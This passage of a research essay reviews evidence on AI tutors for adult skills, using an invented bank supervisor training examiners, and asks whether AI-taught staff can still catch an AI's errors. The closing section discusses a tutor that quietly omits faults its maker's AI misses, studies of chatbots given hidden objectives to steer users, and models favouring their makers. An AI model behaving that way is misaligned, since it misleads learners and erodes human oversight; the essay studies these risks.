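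These are good results for people who were mostly unemployed when they started, and they come from outside the Navy. But Fletcher describes no comparison group, so it is hard to know how the same people would have done after another intensive course. Salaries are also an indirect measure of skill, since they reflect the local job market and help with finding work.

A different company built ITADS, a cheaper tutor for the same Navy job, in 26 months. Ramachandran, Jensen and colleagues explain in *ITADS* that the tutor gave students a list of possible causes for each fault, which they ruled out as they gathered evidence. If a student ruled out a cause too early or settled on one that didn't fit, the software showed the test result that contradicted the decision. Examiners could practise similarly by listing innocent and suspicious explanations for a payment and checking each against the file.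 The Navy could write new exercises for ITADS without going back to the company. The same ability would help an agency keep up with new ways of hiding bad loans.

The ITADS trial was small, and its developers ran it. Ten students used the tutor for ten days spread over nine weeks, while five others only studied the written lessons. With the coaching switched off, the tutored students fully completed 62% of the test exercises, compared with 38% for the others. The tutored students also took 18 minutes less per exercise. Their scores were 19% higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. The test used the tutor's own simulation, which the other students had barely used before. Those students had no other troubleshooting practice either, so the trial cannot show whether ITADS is faster than ordinary practice.

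Interest in such systems has continued, and in November 2022 DARPA (2022) asked for new AI approaches to help adults learn complex subjects such as cyber defence. Matuschak mentions two start-ups with links to the Digital Tutor. One of them, Synthesis, says that it worked with the original team and added modern AI to a tutor for children aged seven to ten, but Matuschak finds it hard to see much connection with the original method. The other, Exquisitive, was founded by a former Acuitus employee and appears to focus on early mathematics. There seems to be no published trial in which technicians used a language-model version of Sherlock or the Digital Tutor.

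Language models could plausibly make such a tutor much cheaper, because they can hold the open conversations that the Digital Tutor could not and can write practice cases quickly. But about half of DARPA's money went to finding excellent teachers of the subject and having them teach it. A language model saves that expense only if it can already supply what those teachers would have taught.

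## What learners can do unaided after using a language-model tutor

Unlike the Digital Tutor, a language model can act as a tutor with little more than written instructions, and schools have used such tutors since 2023. The proposal's fourth premise is that people keep what they gain from an AI tutor after it is gone.

### Why good practice scores can mislead

Suppose a newer examiner at the invented bank supervisor works through a property loan with an AI tutor and finds the circular payments. She may have relied heavily on the tutor's hints, so the agency has to test her without them. It would be better to do this weeks later, with the AI off, using a different kind of case, such as a shipping company whose bank lends it the money to pay its interest. In a test the same afternoon, she might only repeat an explanation she had just read. Even a month later, she might recognise the pattern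 in a loan to another property developer without understanding it.

Memory research also supports delayed tests. According to a summary in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), people retain more when they practise recalling material than when they reread it, and more when they space out the practice. Recall practice can also help with new problems, but only if they require the same principle.

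Practice scores can be misleading, as a large school experiment shows. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee used maths software for one class period. Some, chosen at random, had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among pupils without an AI tutor, this rule raised the share who got three in a row by almost 29 percentage points, but pupils under the rule did no better on a test about a week later than those who had been free to move on.

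Few studies of language-model tutors include a delayed test. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and finds plenty of evidence on how well the tutors teach, much less on what people learn, and least on what they remember later or can apply to new problems.

### When the AI gives answers on request

Unlike an assistant, which lets an examiner sign a finding she didn't work out, a tutor makes her commit to an answer and find her own mistakes.

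Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4 in maths classes at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised without AI, some used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and some used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Both AI groups did better during practice than the pupils without AI. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The hint-only version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than pupils who had practised without AI. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that some pupils may have lost interest once they realised that it would not give them the answers.

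Adults can also learn less when AI helps them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library, a set of ready-made code. According to Anthropic, which published the results, 52 mostly junior developers had up to 35 minutes to build two features, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

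The gap between developers who used AI and those who didn't was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to oversight. Developers without AI made more mistakes during the task, and Anthropic's researchers think that fixing those mistakes taught the developers to find errors.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Seven developers asked it only about concepts and averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix their code, averaged 24% and took the longest. These groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The quiz also came too soon to show what anyone would remember a month later.

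### When students use an ordinary chatbot to learn

Ordinary chatbots don't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI, mainly GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (about 54% against 50%), though this difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

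Part of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, since students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of the gain. They found no cheating a week later.

The researchers read the chat logs and sorted the AI users by what they asked for. The table shows how far each group differed, in standard deviations, from students who had no access to AI.

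| Use of AI | Share of users | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, AI allowed | Essay a week later, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain the topic | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| To explain and to write | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To write the essay | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had the AI write for them handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. However, this group had only about half a dozen students, who may already have cared less about the topic.

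Experiments that steer people towards one kind of use are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers encouraged randomly chosen learners to use an AI for explanations or hints and let the others use the same AI as they liked. In four of the six, the encouraged learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests.

It is less clear why the undergraduates gained from an ordinary chatbot when the developers lost. One likely reason is that the groups had different goals. The undergraduates were told to learn, and those with AI spent about as long on the task as those without it. The developers knew that a quiz was coming but were told to work as quickly as possible. Bank examiners with many files to finish are in the developers' position, so an agency shouldn't expect them to learn from an assistant during ordinary work.

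It also can't rely on their opinion of what they have learned. Contractor and Reyes asked the students without access how much AI would have improved their scores on the second test, and their average guess was 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect.

Outside experiments, there are signs that students often let AI do the work for them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares maths problems that AI can easily do for students with problems that it can't. In supervised tests without AI, the odds of a correct answer on the first kind fell by about 25%, relative to the second, in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. The margin of error is wide, from a 2% fall to a 44% fall, and something else may have changed for the first kind of problem over the same period.

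### Tutors that make learners do the work

The most impressive result for a tutor comes from a Harvard physics course. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes how Kestin and colleagues had undergraduates take one lesson in a well-designed, active class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Students learned about twice as much from the AI lesson, but they took the test immediately, so it doesn't show how long the advantage lasted.

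*StudentBench* (2026) reports that adults preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, gained as much from AI tutors as from human ones. The test again came immediately after the tutoring. The study also had no group that worked through practice questions without a tutor, so the gains may have come from the practice alone.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a British trial that tested whether pupils could move on to something new. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform showed a prewritten hint or opened a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Human tutors read every message that LearnLM drafted and could change it before the pupil saw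 it.

The pupils then tried the same question again. After a chat with a human tutor, 91.2% got it right, compared with 65.4% after a hint. Most of this 26-percentage-point advantage was limited to that question. On the first question of the next topic, 60.7% of the pupils who had chatted with a human tutor were right, compared with 56.2% of those given a hint, a gap of less than five points.

Pupils who had chatted with LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision answered the next topic's first question correctly 66.2% of the time. That was 5.5 percentage points higher than for pupils taught by human tutors, but the difference is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points lower to 12.4 points higher. The supervising tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with almost no changes. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after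 a pupil had understood or lost patience. Without supervision, LearnLM would have sent those messages unchanged.

The school experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues is a cleaner test of what AI adds, because they also randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor inside the same maths software. After a mistake, pupils without AI saw a worked solution, while the tutor took the others through the problem step by step. Pupils with the tutor were then 8.5 percentage points more likely to get their next attempt right, but they worked more slowly and reached fewer questions.

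About a week later, the tutor had made little difference. Its best result was among pupils who had to get three answers right in a row before moving on. On the first exercise they had practised, 40.2% of those with the tutor answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without. That difference is about as large as the gain from the practice itself, but it could be due to chance. The tutor had almost no effect on pupils who were free to move on. Oreopoulos and colleagues think pupils have more reason to use help when they can't go on without understanding their mistake.

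These results came from a single lesson, and a longer trial in Taiwan found clearer gains from matching the difficulty of problems to each pupil. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the pupils had the same AI tutor, which withheld answers until they had made a real effort. Half of them worked through problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the rest, software estimated each pupil's skill and learning speed from their attempts and their conversations with the tutor, then chose the difficulty of the next problem.

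At the end of the course, the pupils took a written exam without digital devices. Among the 770 pupils whose results the researchers analysed, those whose problems the software had chosen scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others. They had completed no more problems but had spent longer on them. Beginners gained about 0.22 standard deviations, while pupils who already knew some programming gained almost nothing. The newer examiners are in some ways beginners, so the choice of files may matter more for them than for the veterans. The trial didn't measure the effect of the AI tutor itself, because every pupil had it.

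### What pupils did when help was one click away

In the longest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo for two years at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khanmigo is the tutor on Khan Academy's practice website, and it asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The trial took place in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in maths. At each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The others continued with their usual lessons, which at most of the schools included other practice software without a conversational tutor.

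Scores on the district's regular maths tests rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. These averages include pupils who had left the sessions because they had caught up. The estimated gain for a pupil who took part throughout the second year was 0.14.

The AI may have contributed little even to this modest gain. For each hour of practice, pupils improved about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without Khanmigo. This may be because pupils used Khanmigo infrequently. Although 96% of them sent it at least one message, the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and asked for help after only 17% of mistakes made during exercises.

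Many of the pupils' messages to Khanmigo took little thought. About 39% were short answers to Khanmigo's questions, and another 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Some of the short answers may have been what the tutor asked for, so the message counts don't prove that pupils weren't thinking.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window of its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically during exercises, but pupils didn't write to it noticeably more often. Khan Academy's leadership has since admitted that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most pupils. The pupils' sessions were compulsory and had a teacher in the room, so requiring examiners to attend a course would not guarantee that they used its tutor.

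### Why the military tutors did so much better

Sherlock 2 produced effect sizes of about 0.8 to 1.3, and the Digital Tutor's were above 3. Contractor and Reyes put the average effect of AI on test scores at 0.19 across 14 other experiments, some of which used ordinary chatbots. Oreopoulos and Low cite an average of about 0.3 for modern human tutoring programmes, which is higher than the AI average but far below what Bloom reported.

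Practice time explains part of the gap with the Digital Tutor. Its students used it six hours a day for 16 weeks, or about 480 hours. A pupil who took part throughout the second year practised for roughly 18 hours, by Oreopoulos and Low's figures. Time can't explain Sherlock's success, though, because technicians used its first version for only about 20 hours.

The tests also differed in breadth. Sherlock taught technicians to find faults in one kind of equipment, and they were then tested on similar faults. Pupils who used Khanmigo took a general maths test that covered far more than anyone could practise in 18 hours, so even a real improvement in fractions would raise their scores only a little. Likewise, an agency that taught its examiners to trace interest payments would see a large gain on a test of payment tracing but a much smaller one on a test of loan review as a whole.

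Effect sizes also depend on the spread of scores, which is usually wider across a school district than among people with the same training and job, so the same improvement can look larger among technicians than among schoolchildren. They also depend on what the comparison group was doing. Sherlock's trainees otherwise saw few difficult faults, while the Tennessee pupils would have been practising maths anyway.

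Motivation probably played a part, since the technicians were learning to do their own jobs and the pupils were in compulsory remedial lessons. About one in eight messages to Khanmigo was something like "idk" or a request for the answer. Examiners who know they will have to sign findings without AI should have motivation closer to the technicians'.

The military projects also put far more work into deciding what to teach. Researchers studied the experts' reasoning and the beginners' mistakes before writing the exercises. LearnLM had a small version of this advantage, because Eedi supplied an explanation of the misunderstanding behind each wrong answer. A school tutor can draw on decades of knowledge about how students misunderstand fractions. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways new examiners misread a credit file, so the agency would have to compile one from its experts.

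These differences make it reasonable to expect more from a well-built tutor for examiners than schools got from Khanmigo. How much more is unclear, and no trial has combined a language model with the military projects' long hours and careful preparation.

### What stronger models might change

The main trials all used models that are now well out of date. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, which also powered Khanmigo at its launch in 2023, and the LearnLM trial ended in June 2025. *StudentBench* points out that AI improves so quickly that a tutor may be obsolete before researchers can publish a study of what people remember months later.

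Better models may not help much with school maths. LearnLM made only five factual errors in 3,617 messages, so a better model would have few errors to eliminate. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pools earlier studies, found no detectable difference in learning between newer and older versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed the newer versions' abilities.

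Loan review could be different, because a tutor has to interpret a credit file correctly to identify why an examiner's reading is wrong, and the models in these trials might often have failed to do that. Stronger models should also be better at detecting when a learner has understood and wants to move on. Oreopoulos and colleagues expect more capable tutors to teach the same material in less time, which would reduce the main drawback they found.

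Better AI also makes it more tempting to hand over the work. In Contractor and Reyes's economic model of learning, students delegate an essay when the AI's version is good enough compared with what they could write themselves, so more of them delegate as AI improves. Similarly, an examiner who knows that the assistant's finding will be better than hers has less reason to write her own, unless the exercise requires her to.

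### Trainee surgeons and practising lawyers

Evidence on adults learning skilled work is thinner, and much of it comes from simulated surgery. The AI in the two brain-surgery trials below assesses how a trainee handles the instruments, so it is quite different from a chatbot. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 70 medical students learned a simulated operation with an AI tutor, with a remote human expert, or without feedback, and those with the AI tutor performed best.

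A later trial, *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills*, had an expert teach in person. Its 97 trainees removed five practice tumours and then a more realistic one, all within 90 minutes. Trainees who received AI feedback as they worked scored higher on a combined performance measure than those taught by an expert. But other experts, who didn't know who had taught each trainee, rated the two groups' operations about the same. The AI may have improved the skills counted in the combined measure more than it improved surgical skill overall.

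*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* reports that medical students who trained with an AI tutor got worse at some technical skills it wasn't teaching. The tutor gave feedback only after each attempt, and its instructions, such as to use less force, lacked the context a surgeon would add. Students who follow such advice can become too slow or hesitant. Similarly, a loan examiner whose tutor rewards her only for finding hidden problems might start to see problems in sound loans.

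These trials also provide little evidence about whether skills last or about learners who already have some skill. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* pools three trials with 281 students, none of whom had surgical experience. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* covers four studies of beginners, all with short training periods.

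Lawyers are a closer match for examiners because they read documents and have to justify a judgement. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes an experiment with about 100 law students, half of whom used AI to summarise a set of legal sources. All of them then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier did better. One of the researchers explains in the Leiter Reports discussion *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) that they had predicted the opposite. He thinks the AI helped students understand the sources.

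That result is encouraging evidence that AI can help people understand a particular set of documents. It doesn't show that they became better at reading documents, because nobody gave them a new set to read alone. An examiner might write a better finding after an AI explains a bank's file to her, but still struggle to understand the next file on her own. When everyone used AI to revise their work in the experiment's last stage, weak memos often improved, but some of the strongest got worse.

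The most relevant trial followed practising patent lawyers for three months. Autor's registration of the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes an AI tool that drafts and criticises patent claims, and training in how to use it. The research team included people from Google. According to The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), 133 lawyers at 11 firms took part. Their work improved by about a third of a standard deviation while they had the AI, and juniors improved the most.

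The researchers then had everyone work without AI. Senior lawyers who had used it earlier kept an advantage of 0.45 standard deviations over those who had not, but Contractor and Reyes report that junior lawyers' unaided work had not improved. The seniors may have known enough to see why a suggestion was good, while the juniors could only accept it. If that is the reason, the supervisor's veteran examiners could learn something from working with a well-designed assistant, but its newer ones would need a tutor. The customer service agents who worked faster during AI outages are a partial exception, since many were new. However, customers told them within minutes whether a suggestion had worked.

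### How to build a tutor for bank examiners

The tutor should have the examiner write a finding before it offers any help, and it should refuse to write one for her. The agency should build both rules into the software instead of relying on a policy. Two of the steering experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed used written guidance on how to learn with AI, and only one of the two improved test scores.

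The tutor should help when the trainee makes a mistake, without waiting for her to ask. The Khanmigo trial suggests that a chat window isn't enough, even if it opens by itself. She should have to use the help to correct her finding, then handle a similar file alone before she moves on. The course could reasonably let her advance after she gets three files right in a row, but the agency shouldn't treat that as proof that she has learned to review loans.

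The agency also has to protect practice time. The Tennessee schools scheduled more than two hours of sessions a week, but cancellations, tests and absences left an average of about half an hour of practice. Examiners with live cases would face similar pressures. Given the research on spaced practice, several short sessions over a few months would probably work better than one intensive week.

Someone should monitor how the tutor affects skills it doesn't teach. Besides counting the faults examiners find, the agency could record how long they spend on each file and how often they object to a sound loan. An experienced examiner should also read some of the tutoring conversations, because LearnLM's supervisors often had to stop it from asking too many questions.

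Finally, the agency should test whether it needs the AI tutor. It could have its newer examiners study the same old files for the same number of hours, with half randomly assigned to use the tutor and half to use an expert's written answers. Two months later, both groups would review unfamiliar files without any AI. If they did equally well, the agency could spend the tutor money on more files and more time to practise.

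## Whether staff taught by an AI can still check that AI

Suppose a newer examiner at the invented bank supervisor finishes a course with an AI tutor. She reviews twenty old files with the AI off and finds most of the faults, so the agency has her check the AI's draft findings. The proposal's fifth premise is that she will catch the AI's mistakes, including those her tutor would also make. Her test result is weak evidence for this, because she can still make the AI's mistakes when working without it.

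### Three kinds of dependence

The most obvious kind of dependence is being unable to do the work without the AI, which an unaided test measures. The Turkish pupils who practised with ordinary GPT-4 and then did worse in an exam had this problem. MIT Media Lab describes a milder case, in which a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it but did not improve their unaided skill on average.

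An examiner who can work alone may still judge answers by a standard she learned from the AI. Suppose her tutor always treated a developer's loan as sound if the interest arrived on time. She could review such a loan without help and defend her finding well, but she would be relying on the tutor's rule. If the agency had an AI write the answer key for her test, she would get full marks for rating a bad loan as sound.

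She may also miss the same faults as the AI, a problem called shared error. This can happen even if she distrusts the AI and has a human teacher, for instance if she learned from findings that began as AI drafts. Even with a correct answer key, she might lose only a mark or two for the missed faults, because an AI good enough to use finds most of the faults in a typical set of files. Someone who finds the same ones will pass.

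### How a better examiner can leave more faults unfound

Suppose the AI misses a share p of the faults in a set of files, and an examiner working alone misses a share q. If their misses are unrelated, both of them miss pq of the faults. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share is larger:

share both miss = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is zero when the misses are unrelated and rises as they overlap more. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each fault scores 1 when someone misses it and 0 when they find it, the two sets of scores have standard deviations √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Then r is the amount by which the share of faults both miss exceeds pq, divided by the product of the standard deviations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for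 two AI checkers that both accept a false claim.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula. The AI misses 10% of faults in every row.

| Examiner | Correlation with the AI's misses | Faults she finds alone | Share of the AI's misses she catches | Faults nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untutored | 0 | 60% | 60% | 4% |
| Tutored | 0 | 80% | 80% | 2% |
| Tutored | 1/6 | 80% | 60% | 4% |
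| Tutored | 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 8% |

Of a thousand faults, the AI misses 100. The untutored examiner catches 60 of those and leaves 40. The tutored examiner in the last row does much better on an unaided test, but she catches only 20 of the 100 and leaves 80. If her misses were unrelated to the AI's, tutoring would have halved the number of faults left, from 40 to 20. Tutoring leaves more faults than no tutoring once the correlation between her misses and the AI's exceeds 1/6.

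The comparison favors the untutored examiner, because some faults are hard for everyone and her misses would probably overlap with the AI's too. If the correlation between her misses and the AI's were 0.2, she would leave about 7% of faults unfound, and the tutored examiner would leave fewer as long as the correlation for the tutored examiner stayed below about 0.41. The agency therefore needs to know both how much tutoring raises the correlation and how high it ends up.

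The share of faults that both the AI and the examiner miss also can't exceed the share the AI misses. If the AI missed only 2% of faults, the two together would miss at most 2%, however badly the examiner had been taught. This is a good reason to want a better AI, but it doesn't help to justify the examiner's job, because the only faults she can catch that the AI doesn't are in that 2%.

### People who keep an AI's mistakes after it is gone

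Experimental evidence from simple tasks suggests that people pick up an AI's errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether an image contained more dark or more light cells. Some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI above each image. The AI was right about every kind of image except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always got wrong. People could easily see the right answer for themselves.

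In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 images, with about half of the people using the AI, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. While they had the AI, its users misclassified 35% of the images it got wrong. Without it they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% among people who had never had it. They also tended to extend the AI's mistake to new images that were exactly half dark and half light.

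These people would have passed an ordinary unaided test. Across the four kinds of image with a right answer in the final phase, they classified about 94% correctly, compared with about 98% for people who had never had the AI. An examiner would see the problem only by separately scoring the images the AI was weak on.

The third experiment showed even less recovery. People misclassified 37% of the critical images with the AI and 33% after it was removed, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, so knowing that the AI was fallible did not stop people from copying it.

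Starting without the AI did not protect people either. Another group first classified 40 images alone and got only 7% of the critical ones wrong, but their error rate rose to 37% when the AI was introduced. This is a concern for plans like Brookings', which would have people learn a task before they get AI. But 40 easy images are much less preparation than a professional education.

The averages Vicente and Matute report imply rough values for the correlation between people's mistakes and the AI's, which they do not report directly. The correlation is about 0.3 in the second experiment and a little under 0.5 in the third for people who had just stopped using the AI, and between 0.1 and 0.2 for people who had not yet used it. These values depend on the mix of images, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation for loan files, but they make the table's last row look less extreme.

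The same researchers have since repeated the result and tested a remedy. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the final experiment, with 243 people, the critical error rate after the AI was removed was 24% for users who hadn't been warned, 15% for those who had, and 6% for people who had never had the AI. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was still giving recommendations. A warning takes little effort to give, so it is worth including in a course, but the agency shouldn't rely on it.

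*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports similar results from separate experiments. People judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They switched to the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements, and their own judgements became more biased. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions, apparently because they had guessed its criteria.

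We should be careful about applying this to tutoring, because the simulated AI gave bare labels, as an assistant might, and nobody told participants whether they had classified an image correctly. The final phase also came straight after the AI-assisted one. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to start paying attention again, in which case the errors would fade. Participants may instead have learned a wrong rule, which could last. A tutor that explains its reasons might make a wrong rule easier to spot or more convincing.

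Experts may also be harder to sway. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that language models had influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a website where practised forecasters estimate the chances of future events. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch, the forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but their movement towards the true outcomes explained this shift. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. Its forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, and a newer bank examiner would not be.

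### Would a tutor from another developer help?

The agency could buy its tutor from one developer and its drafting AI from another, hoping that they make different mistakes. Their mistakes would probably differ to some extent, but less than the agency might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

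Legal questions are closer to what courts and auditors handle. When models got a question wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about one question in seven, the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

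*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated how many independent judges a group of models is equivalent to. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula divides the number of judges by 1 plus the average correlation times the number of other judges, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

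Kohli's test counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings. Still, groups of people were about twice as independent as the models, according to a rougher estimate. An agency that replaced several human reviewers with several AIs might therefore lose more independence than it expected.

More recent models also share errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that errors had correlations of 0.40 to 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.38 to 0.46 between models from different families. In a larger test, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so the true figure may be lower. But the observed 5.2% was more than double the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models, which suggests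 that comparing two AIs at a time can understate how often all of them fail together.

Gorbett and colleagues ran the most direct test of switching developers. They used simple classifiers, called probes, that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because a less similar model may also be less accurate, which increases the pq term in the joint-miss formula.

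Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. An agency would therefore do better to run both AIs on its own files and count the faults that both miss than to choose by developer. No such count exists for loan review. These studies also didn't test people taught by the models. A trainee won't pick up all of her tutor's mistakes, so her misses may overlap less with the drafting AI's than her tutor's do.

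### Whether learners notice a tutor's mistakes

A tutor's mistakes would matter less if trainees caught them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested whether learners do this by building mistakes into a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. The 177 learners also had an online textbook and search engines, and could earn a small bonus for reporting a problem. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

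Learners whose chatbot made errors also got only 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made none. Many of the learners shown errors had checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which is a poor strategy for someone new to a subject. Those who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, and those who knew less about statistics had larger drops in their practice scores.

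Some errors are easier to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the AI invented birds and fish in a question about owning cats and dogs, which might annoy a student but would probably not mislead her. In eight others, it wrongly explained a basic type of variable in language that sounded correct. An AI tutor for bank staff that invented a borrower would do less lasting harm than one that gave a plausible but wrong explanation of when a bank may extend a loan.

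Changing how the chatbot answers can help a little. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that shorter answers made learners better at spotting faulty logic. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. If a tutor expresses the same uncertainty about every answer, the learner can't use it to decide which answers to check.

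An agency could have the tutor make some deliberate mistakes, then count how many each examiner catches. This would be a good measurement, but it is unproven as training, since the learners with a bonus and a textbook still missed most of the errors. The tutor would have to reveal every planted error soon afterwards, or examiners would learn the mistake. It would also make sense to start late in the course, because Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests withholding such chatbots until students have learned the basics.

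A more basic limit of planted errors is that somebody has to think of them, so they can't include faults that neither the agency nor its AI knows about. A retired examiner could supply some errors that the AI overlooks, such as passing a developer's loan because the interest arrives on time. If the AI writes the errors, an examiner might catch all of them and still miss the circular payments.

### A tutor that would gain from weak oversight

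The tutor's errors discussed so far are accidental. The problem is harder when the tutor or its maker benefits from examiners missing certain faults. For example, the company that sells the tutor might also sell the drafting AI, or the agency might oversee the companies that build such models. The tutor could then say only true things but rarely show trainees the faults that the company's AI misses.

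Suppose those faults make up 10% of the total. An examiner who learned to find 90% of the others but none of these would find 81% of all faults on an unaided test, well above the untutored examiner's 60%. But she would catch none of the faults the AI misses, and checking the lessons for mistakes would not reveal this gap.

Teaching can become selective without anyone planning it. A company would naturally build exercises around faults that its AI can grade reliably, which would leave out faults the AI can't detect. If the company judged the tutor by trainees' scores, it would also have a reason to drop cases that confused them.

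Two more general arguments suggest that such problems could grow unnoticed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could erode human influence in small steps, without any coordinated attempt to take power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's participation, and this incentive weakens as AI replaces those people. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains influence over a user as the user stops second-guessing it. Testing each answer for harm before launch would miss this, because the influence builds up over many answers. An AI tutor would be well placed to gain influence this way, because it has a trainee's attention for months.

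The observed evidence is much more limited. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions on which tactics to use. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,035 people, in which one of the hidden aims was to make users more dependent on the assistant. The experimenters gave the AI its aim in these studies, so the results can show that an AI could mislead a trainee, but not that any AI on sale would try to.

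There is some evidence that ordinary models favour the companies that made them. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models play down controversies about their makers. Models from Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no partiality towards the maker) to 1 (complete partiality). *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI, and varied which company the question mentioned. Two GPT models did not change their estimates when the company was their own maker, OpenAI.

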